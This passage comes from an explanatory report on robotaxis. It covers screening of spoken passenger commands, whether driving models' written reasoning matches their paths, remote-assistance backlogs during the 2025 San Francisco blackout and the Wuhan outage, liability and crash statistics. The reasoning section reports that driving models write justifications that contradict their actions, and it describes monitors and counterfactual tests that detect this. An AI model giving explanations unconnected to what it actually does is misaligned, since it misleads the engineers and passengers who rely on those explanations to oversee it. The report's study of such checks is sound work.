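| Below 0.2 | Carries it out, unless it has nothing to do with driving |

The system never passes the words of a refused command to the driving step. When it accepts a command, it also predicts the consequences of each possible action and rules out those that look dangerous if a safe one exists.

This check should stop "ignore the one-way sign and keep going", because the passenger is openly asking the car to break the law. It would probably allow "take the next right" even if the turn were illegal, because the wording doesn't show that. The later check might miss it too, since an illegal turn on an empty street doesn't look dangerous. The 0.2 threshold is also permissive. If the estimates are well calibrated, nearly one in five commands that score just below it are unsafe.

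A safer design would use the language model only to convert the sentence into a simple request, such as "turn right at the next junction", and pass that to ordinary routing software, which would reject a prohibited turn. The system in *Jev with Foresight* partly does this by adding a standard version of each accepted command to the passenger's own words, but it only recognises commands to stop, change lanes or let another vehicle merge, not to turn at a junction. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits on a model's driving still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

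A strict screen can also make the car too cautious. *Vision and Language* warns that a planner that gives too much weight to words such as "stop" or "wait" may hesitate or freeze where it should go. If a nervous passenger says "careful" at every junction, the car could block traffic.

### Does the written reasoning match the path?

Some models write a short explanation before they produce a path, such as "turning right because the street ahead is one-way". This could help a passenger or an engineer check whether the car understood an instruction, but only if the explanation influenced the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models derive both the explanation and the path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend explicitly on the explanation. Such a car might write that the street ahead is one-way but turn right because it is in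 a turn-only lane.

NVIDIA tried to connect a model's reasoning to its actions in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). According to *Commit2Drive*, its training rewarded agreement between the two. The problem persists, though, and *Commit2Drive* cites several audits that found driving models' reasoning was often poorly grounded in the scene or only weakly connected to the car's path.

Training a model to predict paths more accurately doesn't reliably solve this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared several training methods. The models trained to minimise displacement error predicted paths best, but were also among the most likely to write justifications that contradicted their actions. Even so, one of these methods made the reasoning about 15 per cent more faithful overall than ordinary training on examples, so improving accuracy doesn't necessarily make reasoning less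 faithful. A method called Pinocchio, which rewards consistency, produced the most faithful reasoning and increased path error by only about 5 per cent.

To find out whether the reasoning causes the path, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) alters the written reasoning and measures the effect on the path. It also removes from the image an object that the reasoning relied on, then runs the model again from the start. In the one-way example, a researcher could change "one-way" to "two-way" in the text. If the car still turns right, the written reasoning probably didn't cause the turn.

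Checking whether the car's text matches its path while it is driving is a weaker test. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that does this, which is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene and the path is only a list of coordinates. Such a monitor can detect when a car outputs "turning right" but goes straight, though it can't determine whether a car that does turn right is doing so for the reason given in the text.

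### Is there enough time?

Written reasoning also takes time, because the model produces it one token at a time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* calls wordy reasoning too slow for real-time driving. A 40-token explanation written at 40 tokens a second takes one second, in which a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres. According to City News Service's *Battle Lines Drawn as China Carmakers Challenge Tesla in Self-Driving*, the Chinese carmaker XPeng's second-generation system leaves out the intermediate language step and responds in under 80 milliseconds, in which the same car travels about 0.9 metres. The survey warns that a faster model may keep the better driving it learned from written reasoning but lose the link between reasons and actions.

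Some instructions don't need such a fast response. If a passenger asks the car to take the next right and the turn is 100 metres away, the car has about nine seconds to interpret the request, check the turn and ask the passenger a question, while its ordinary planner keeps controlling the car. But if the passenger says "Watch out for that bike", the car should already be braking by the end of the sentence.

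Plain language may therefore be most useful when the car has already stopped. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes several incidents in which driverless cars stood in traffic and police officers couldn't move them without help from remote staff. An officer who could say "pull into that car park" might clear the road sooner, and the car would have time to check the request. The car would also have to verify who was speaking, since anyone can shout an order. Even text on a sign can mislead a model that can read it.

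## What happens when many cars ask for help at once?

The remote staff who can get a stopped robotaxi moving may be busy with other cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead lights by themselves, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. That evening, there were so many requests that some cars waited at junctions and blocked the streets.

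### The evening of 20 December

The most detailed timeline is in Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues the permits robotaxi companies need to carry passengers. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The first signals failed at about noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble at them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. The cars are designed to wait for an answer to this kind of request, so some stayed where they were. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

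At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the surge to the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may also have contributed, because the sun set a few minutes before 5 pm and an unlit signal is harder to see on a dark street than in daylight.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo points out that not all the stops were due to dark signals, as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour may have held up some cars. The 96 per cent figure doesn't show how serious the stops were, because a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes and then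 drove on counts the same as one that blocked it for two. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The city's transport agency replied to Waymo's filing for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo car also made an ambulance 40 minutes late. The agency considers its figures too low because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

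Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips, but it doesn't free cars that are already waiting, and cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark junctions.

The city's records also cast some doubt on Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

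SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary is the number of stops, which were made by at most 829 cars.

### How a backlog builds

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly assistants can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each meets a dark junction every two minutes, which makes 400 encounters a minute. If 35 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, together they can handle 70 requests a minute. If one encounter in ten prompts a request, 40 arrive each minute and the assistants keep up.

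If one encounter in four prompts a request, 100 arrive in the first minute, 30 more than the assistants can clear. The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car meets no new junctions and so sends no new requests. If *W* cars are waiting or being served, only 800 − *W* are still driving, and the backlog stops growing when they send exactly 70 requests a minute:

(800 − *W*) / 2 × 1/4 = 70, so *W* = 240

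At that point, 30 per cent of the fleet is standing still. A car waits 240/70 minutes, or nearly three and a half, for an answer that takes the assistant 30 seconds. The backlog nears this level within about 20 minutes.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Situation | Cars waiting or being served | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter in ten prompts a request | 20 | 30 seconds |
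| One in four | 240 | 3 min 26 s |
| One in four, and each request takes 40 seconds | 380 | 7 min 14 s |
| One in four, with 50 assistants | 47 | 30 seconds |
| 15 per cent, with 35 assistants | 29 | 30 seconds |

If each request takes ten seconds longer, the backlog grows by 140 cars. Adding 15 assistants nearly eliminates the backlog. The example assumes requests arrive evenly, so real waits would be somewhat longer.

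The invented cars also meet dark junctions far more often than Waymo's cars did. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, an average of about 19 a minute over the six hours before the suspension. Even if every crossing had prompted a request, ten assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have kept up. The number of crossings alone doesn't explain the overload. The crossings may have been concentrated around 5 pm, the answers may have taken minutes, or too few of the assistants on duty may have been certified for that question. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long its assistants took to answer them.

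In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests two other possible causes. The cars may have rejected whatever the assistants proposed, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests may have worked poorly once requests exceeded capacity. Waymo's later description of a backlog fits the second explanation better.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. GSMinfo mentions six at one junction in Fisherman's Wharf and seven across a road at Alamo Square. In a line of stopped cars, answering the second car doesn't help until the first one moves, so assistants who take requests in order of arrival can waste much of their time. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems.

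### Why average staffing says little

On an ordinary day, requests are nearly independent. One car stops for cones while another, miles away, stops behind a delivery van. If a fleet sends 40 such requests a minute on average, it will send more than 70 in one minute by chance only about once every four months, and the assistants will clear the excess a minute later.

In a blackout the requests are correlated, because a single cause makes hundreds of cars ask for the same help. Such a surge barely changes the yearly average, which would go from 40 requests a minute to 40.007 if the rate rose to 100 for one hour. Waymo's ordinary ratio of about one assistant to 43 cars therefore shows little about how the company would manage in an emergency. Sharing assistants between cities helps when only one city has an emergency, though cars elsewhere then wait longer. It helps much less when an earthquake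 or a software fault affects most of the fleet.

Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for such failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, given what happened in a blackout. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, also wants Waymo to be able to add staff quickly. The extra staff would have to be trained and ready to log in at once, because in the example above, somebody who needs half an hour to start work arrives after the backlog has formed.

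### One answer for a whole district

It takes less effort to answer the question once for all the cars. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dead, and that the software fails to detect the light on one working signal in 1,000. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50 per cent chance of being dead, so it makes sense for the car to ask. If nine in ten signals in a marked region are dead, that chance rises to 99.99 per cent, and the car has little reason to ask.

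The mark can become dangerous when the power returns. If nobody removes it, the chance is back at 50 per cent while the car still assumes 99.99 per cent. The car might then stop at a red light it can't see, take its turn and drive into traffic that has a green light. Unlike an assistant's wrong answer, which affects one car, a wrong mark affects every car in the district. Somebody also has to decide where the district ends and when the power is back, and the electricity company's estimates on 20 December were too optimistic.

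Waymo has also introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. If staff had marked the region in the first five minutes, most of the backlog might never have formed.

The third change is to ask less often. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. In the example, reducing requests from 25 to 15 per cent of encounters helps more than hiring 15 assistants. However, some of the omitted requests would have let an assistant catch a mistake, so before Waymo drops the check, it needs to know how often assistants answered "no" at dark signals. It hasn't published that figure.

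City officials can also send an instruction for a whole area, but this didn't work well on 20 December. At 5:32 pm the fire department sent a crew to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city told the companies to keep their cars away and repeated the message five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked another fire crew, and at 5:53 pm a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo, trying to get the car removed. SFMTA describes a similar failure on 8 June 2025, when Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

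California's two-minute deadline for passing on such orders, in force since July 2026, should speed up the first step. But a car waiting for an assistant's answer can't obey an order to leave, so the assistants would have to deal with the cars in the emergency area before any others. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the law, officials must also tell the company as soon as practicable when the emergency is over, which reduces the risk that a closure lasts longer than necessary.

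### Taking the cars off the road in time

Remote instructions cannot move a car that has run out of power. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, and Waymo cars blocked junctions as the crowd went home. Some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in the gridlock used up their batteries. Each dead car also lengthens the jam, which drains the other cars' batteries further.

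Floods also affect many cars at once. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, after the cars had got stuck. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that for the next storm, the company agreed to stop on 23 November, before the heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived.

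Pausing service in advance is the most reliable of these measures, since parked cars don't need help or block anyone. But it only works for predictable events, and it removes the taxis when some people may need them most. For blackouts and earthquakes, the company needs a plan for cars already on the road. San Francisco wants the state to require such plans, make companies test them in exercises with the city, and scale the requirements to fleet size.

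### When the connection fails

In San Francisco the assistants could still reach the cars. Smith points out that if the blackout had also shut down the mobile networks, the cars might have received no answers.

Something like this may have happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when many robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road. The police put the number at more than 100 and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their routine for reaching a safe stop and made them stop where they were. The article doesn't name a source for this explanation, so it is less certain than the stoppage itself.

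If the explanation is right, more assistants would have made no difference. The cars needed to be able to leave the traffic lane by themselves, as Waymo says its cars do when they lose a stable connection. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would similarly require the automated driving system to handle the situation itself, using equipment in the car, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

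A company could test this by cutting the connection to a moving car on a closed track and checking where it stops. But testing one car isn't enough, because if 100 cars lose the connection on the same road, the first few may fill the shoulder and the others will need somewhere else to go.

San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China stopped granting robotaxi permits after the Wuhan incident and resumed some months later. In early July, most of Baidu's Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks.

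### Is a stopped car safe where it stands?

Some of the Wuhan cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. At 50 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs nearly 70 metres to stop. If a lorry ahead hides the stationary robotaxi and swerves round it at the last moment, the driver behind may have much less distance than that. The police reported no injuries, but according to ifeng several vehicles rear-ended the stopped cars.

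The passengers had no good choice either. One car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Passengers could open the doors, and some got out, but others were afraid to step into the traffic. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* mentions local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours. When a Waymo car can't continue, the company tells passengers to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may leave if they judge it best. That advice is sound at a dark junction with slow traffic, but much less so in the middle lane of a fast road.

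Smith has argued for four years that SAE International's definition of a safe stop, which can include stopping in a traffic lane, needs a minimum requirement. He says a system is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4 if the car waits for help in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't stop.

A car with broken steering may have no better option than to stop in its lane, so a ban on all such stops would go too far. But most of the cars in San Francisco could still drive, as Waymo's own figure of over 96 per cent shows. A car that only needs an answer could wait at the kerb before the junction, if there is room, and leave the lane free for the ambulance.

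## Does needing remote instruction defeat the purpose of automation?

A robotaxi that waits at the kerb for an answer leaves the lane free, but its passenger goes nowhere until a person replies. Some critics think this dependence undermines the case for removing the driver. Their objections appear in separate texts and are strongest when put together:

- A car that needs a person isn't autonomous.
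- The car gets help only when its software detects that it needs help.
- A person who watched the car constantly could catch its other mistakes, but the company would then be paying for a driver again.
- When an assistant's wrong answer contributes to a crash, it is unclear who is responsible.

If all this is true, a company that removes the driver must give up either some of the safety or most of the savings, and anyone its cars injure will find it harder to get compensation.

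Missy Cummings told Physics Today that truly self-driving cars don't exist, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. On the podcast The Deep View, she said the biggest misconception about self-driving cars is that "they're actually self-driving". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats autonomy as a matter of degree, arguing that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) calls their products "human-assisted driving systems".

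In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman attributes many robotaxi incidents to cars that didn't detect that they needed to ask for remote help. The worst example is a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian, misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over with her trapped underneath. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car had sent a crash alert to its remote centre but didn't wait for a reply before it dragged her.

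The labour objection is simplest for trucks. The Irish Times (2025) said the investment case for driverless trucks looks weaker if a company must pay someone to sit in each one. Paying someone to watch each truck from an office would have the same effect.

None of these critics defends the whole argument. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman writes that needing help with unfamiliar situations doesn't make the technology a failure, but he wants companies to admit that the helpers affect safety.

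### People left with only the hard cases

Concern about the people who help automated systems is older than driverless cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits try to eliminate operators because they consider them unreliable, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. Operators then have to handle the hardest situations without the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

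Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom use it. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge reports that in plants run by hand, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A remote assistant has only seconds to understand the situation. Koopman thinks that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to take over in a crisis, and that poor video or missing sound can make it even harder for someone who isn't in the car.

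Having someone watch the car constantly doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Cummings measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and told Physics Today that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes, even though they were driving rather than just watching. A remote supervisor assigned to a single robotaxi that rarely makes mistakes would cost as much as a driver and probably still miss some of them.

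Military drone crews provide evidence about operating vehicles remotely. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, studied them for her doctorate, and Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her findings. Drone operators were overloaded in emergencies and bored in between, and their controls were so confusing that one crew shut down the engine when it meant to launch a missile. She believes similar confusion about controls contributed to a recent shuttle-bus crash in Orlando. Bainbridge's ironies also persist in newer equipment than she wrote about. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where they persist.

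Remote assistance on request avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving well. Assistants who are shared among many cars also stay in practice. Bainbridge points out that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience. If the cars request help a tenth as often, the company can employ a tenth as many assistants, and each will still handle as many requests as before.

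The questions will be harder, though, since the software will have learned to handle the easy ones. Practice also can't prepare an assistant for the rarest scenes. A scene that arises once in 10 million miles comes up about every two and a half weeks across Waymo's fleet, but each of 300 assistants would see it about once in 14 years.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

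She also explains when a design may rely on a person. If a failure develops within seconds, the automation must respond by itself, and if it can't do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. If stopping is simple and does little harm, the system should stop automatically and give the person time to think. A taxi beside a quiet kerb can do this, but one in the middle lane of a freeway is closer to an aircraft in flight, which can't stop.

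### Is advice a kind of driving?

Waymo's main reply is that its assistants give advice and don't drive. At the Senate hearing in February 2026, the company called this advice "just one additional input". Koopman answered that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer that sets a modern car's power.

A remote assistant has less direct control than a driver pressing the accelerator, because a robotaxi won't follow a suggestion into a cyclist it has detected. But if the car has asked what a signal means, the answer may decide whether it moves. In January 2024, an assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider who had the right of way fell, apparently while reacting to it. No injuries were reported. Axios describes a Waymo case, possibly the same one, in which the light looked yellow in the assistant's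 video but had already turned red. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, concludes that assistants perform parts of the driving task, even though they don't steer.

Companies can also point out that SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote assistance. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars arguably drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while they request help. That seems a poor fit, since a person must supervise a Level 2 car's driving, and a remote assistant looking at traffic cones isn't also watching for cyclists. But he is right that the standard doesn't deal with safety, so a car can meet the definition of Level 4 and still depend on its assistants in an unacceptably dangerous way.

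Human drivers also rely on remote advice. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, mentions taxi drivers who radio their dispatchers and truckers who ask their fleet managers about severe weather. Nobody takes these calls as proof that the drivers are incompetent. The comparison is loose, because dispatchers don't tell taxi drivers what colour a traffic light is. Miller also compares assistants to air traffic controllers, but this helps the critics more than Waymo, since controllers monitor aircraft continuously and pilots must normally follow their instructions.

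His better argument is that a car that never asked for help would have to freeze or guess whenever it was uncertain, and both are worse than asking. He also argues that waiting for a car that can handle everything would mean waiting forever, while about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. That is the most lives driverless cars could save each year, and the few thousand taxis now running in some cities save fewer.

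A lift may be the closest comparison. It has an emergency phone, but nobody thinks that makes it manual. If passengers had to use the phone on every other journey, though, the building would need a lift attendant again. Similarly, whether a car is autonomous depends on how often it needs a person, which is why Markey's version of the objection is better than Cummings's. The companies won't disclose the rate, but their staffing limits how high it can be.

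### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

Koopman uses a thought experiment to argue that someone called an assistant can still be a driver. A shuttle follows a fixed path, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. If she sets off on red and hits someone, she is responsible. The company then moves her to a remote centre with a video feed and replaces her pedals with buttons marked "stop" and "go". Later, the shuttle starts obeying most lights by itself while she supervises. Eventually it is reliable enough that she only has to say whether a light is red or green when it prompts her.

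Finally, the company changes her job title to "assistant" and announces that she doesn't drive. She still sends the shuttle through the junction by pressing "go", so in Koopman's view she has stopped being a driver only in the company's description of her job.

However, her task shrank from watching the whole street to seeing only what the shuttle asks about. It would be unfair to blame her if the shuttle hit a cyclist she was never asked to look for, though somebody should be responsible for identifying the colour of the light. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, addresses this by replacing "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, each with a part in safety: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the Austin school bus would be a decision-maker.

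The job title affects how a crash victim can seek compensation. If a human driver is negligent, the victim can sue the driver and often the driver's employer. If the law treats the machine as the only driver, the victim has to bring a product liability claim, which Koopman calls expensive, difficult and more likely to fail. A lawyer interviewed in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* says courts could apply the familiar rules for drivers and employers if a statute named the remote driver as the vehicle's operator. Victims could still bring product liability claims.

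Oklahoma's law instead makes the automated driving system itself responsible for traffic violations, although a computer can't pay a fine or go to prison. Koopman imagines a fatal crash there, caused by a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Central America, and concludes that literally nobody would be responsible. That is an overstatement, because he also says the victim's family could bring a product liability claim.

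Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever its computer is engaged. A wrong answer from a remote assistant would be no excuse, because the computer accepted it. He advises against blaming the assistant, who would become a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main purpose is to take the blame when a machine fails. He also wants companies to log who took part in each exchange, and states to require assistants to work where their courts have jurisdiction.

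Texas already partly settles who is responsible by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. The confusion therefore comes from how particular states write their laws, and legislatures can fix it without putting drivers back in the cars.

### How much labour does a robotaxi save?

Waymo has 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost about $0.70 per car-hour, compared with $30 for a driver.

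This calculation is too favorable to Waymo, because some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked, and a taxi company wouldn't pay anyone to drive those. Waymo's cars cover four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, including waits, they spend about 267,000 hours a week on the road, which is nearly 1,600 cars at any moment. Each assistant covers about 23 of these cars, at a cost of $1.32 per car per hour. With 400,000 rides a week, assistance costs about 88 cents a ride, while drivers would cost $20.

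| Arrangement | Working cars per person | Cost per working car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A driver in each car, or a remote watcher for each | 1 | $30.00 |
| One remote supervisor for ten cars | 10 | $3.00 |
| 70 assistants on request | 23 | $1.32 |
| 70 assistants and 430 other support staff | 3 | $9.45 |

The calculation leaves out several kinds of work:

- support staff who talk to riders
- roadside crews who fetch stuck cars
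- people who clean, charge and repair the fleet
- extra assistants for emergencies such as the San Francisco blackout
- engineers and mapping staff

Waymo hasn't published how many people do these jobs, so the 430 in the table is only an illustration. At the same wage, support workers would cost as much as drivers only if nearly 1,600 of them were on duty around the clock. Axios reports that half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and the assumed wage may be too high for them. The newsletter *Understanding AI*, quoted by Human Progress, called 70 a "surprisingly small number" with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. But saving on drivers doesn't guarantee a profit, because the cars and their sensors also cost money.

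Staffing also limits how much help the cars can get, because with one assistant for 23 working cars, each car can receive at most 2.6 minutes of attention per hour, or less than 5 per cent of its time on the road. "Babysitting" is therefore a misleading word for what Waymo's assistants do. The undisclosed request rate still matters, because even a few short answers an hour would make a big difference to safety if each prevented a violation.

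A company could also have each supervisor watch several cars, which costs less but also adds less to help on request. In a comment under Koopman's article, a reader reports hearing that Chinese companies have reached ten or more cars per supervisor. This is hearsay, but ten is a useful example. With ten cars per supervisor, supervision costs a tenth as much per car as a driver. If each car needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the ten will need it at once for about six minutes a day. The supervisor also has to divide her attention among ten screens, so she is less likely to notice a car that makes a mistake without asking for help.

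### Are the cars safer, counting the help they get?

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table's counts for human drivers are Waymo's estimates for average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. For the three broadest categories, these estimates were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
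|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The serious-injury figure has no such adjustment. Because it is based on only three serious crashes, the true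 reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still a large advantage.

The independent study by IIHS found a smaller reduction. Its researchers read the reports of 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged and judged that in 22 per cent of them a reasonable person would have called the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these more serious crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

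According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The study ended in 2024, so it doesn't cover most of Waymo's recent growth. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

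Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists several reasons for caution. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An attentive driver might crash half as often as the average, but that is still about two crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 1.28. Quartz (2026) also reports the criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads they have already mapped.

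A higher share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark. That may just mean that robotaxis drive more at night, since the share isn't adjusted for miles driven.

These figures measure the cars together with their assistants, so they are direct evidence against the claim that a car which needs help must be less safe than a human driver. They don't show how much the assistants contributed. Most of the advantage probably comes from the software, because an assistant can't react in time to prevent a sudden collision. Stopping to ask for help may even cause some crashes. In Waymo's own figures, the cars' advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, 88 of which caused injuries, against an expected 169. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less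 often. Nobody has published how many of the cars hit from behind had stopped to wait for an answer.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the cars by millions of miles of consistent data, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. That makes sense for deciding whether the cars are safer overall, but the data doesn't show whether they can handle a particular rare situation, because a rare situation hardly affects the average.

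Suppose that one in 1,000 serious crashes among human drivers happens at a stopped school bus. Over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious crashes, including 0.06 at school buses. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses but 95 per cent safer everywhere else, they would have about 0.6 serious crashes at buses and 2.9 elsewhere. The overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95 to 94 per cent. There would be a 56 per cent chance that no serious crash had happened at a bus yet, so nobody could detect the problem from crash figures alone.

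Many of the failures that involve remote assistance, such as passing a loading school bus or delaying an ambulance, don't count as crashes. To match police records, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The moped rider in San Francisco fell without hitting the Waymo car, so the comparison would have excluded the incident even if the rider had been injured.

The overall record is a good reason to allow the service, but the repeated failures still justify making the company fix a known hazard or keep its cars away from it. Ten violations after a company has announced a fix, even if they injure no one, may be better evidence of how well it corrects mistakes than another ten million ordinary miles.

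### What does a stranded rider lose?

For people who can't drive, a robotaxi's main benefit may be independence. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues that policymakers should use the cars to expand mobility for people with disabilities and people with low incomes. A blind passenger who can summon a car at any hour doesn't need a friend to drive her, and it makes little difference to her independence if a remote assistant in Michigan spends 30 seconds advising the car about traffic cones.

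A long wait is a bigger problem, especially for some disabled passengers. A sighted passenger who can walk may be able to get out and find another ride, but a blind passenger may not know whether it is safe to open the door, and a passenger in a wheelchair may be unable to get down to the road. A human driver could move to a better place, describe the surroundings or help with the ramp, but a robotaxi waiting for instructions can do none of these. During the wait, the passenger loses both time and the independence the car was supposed to give her.

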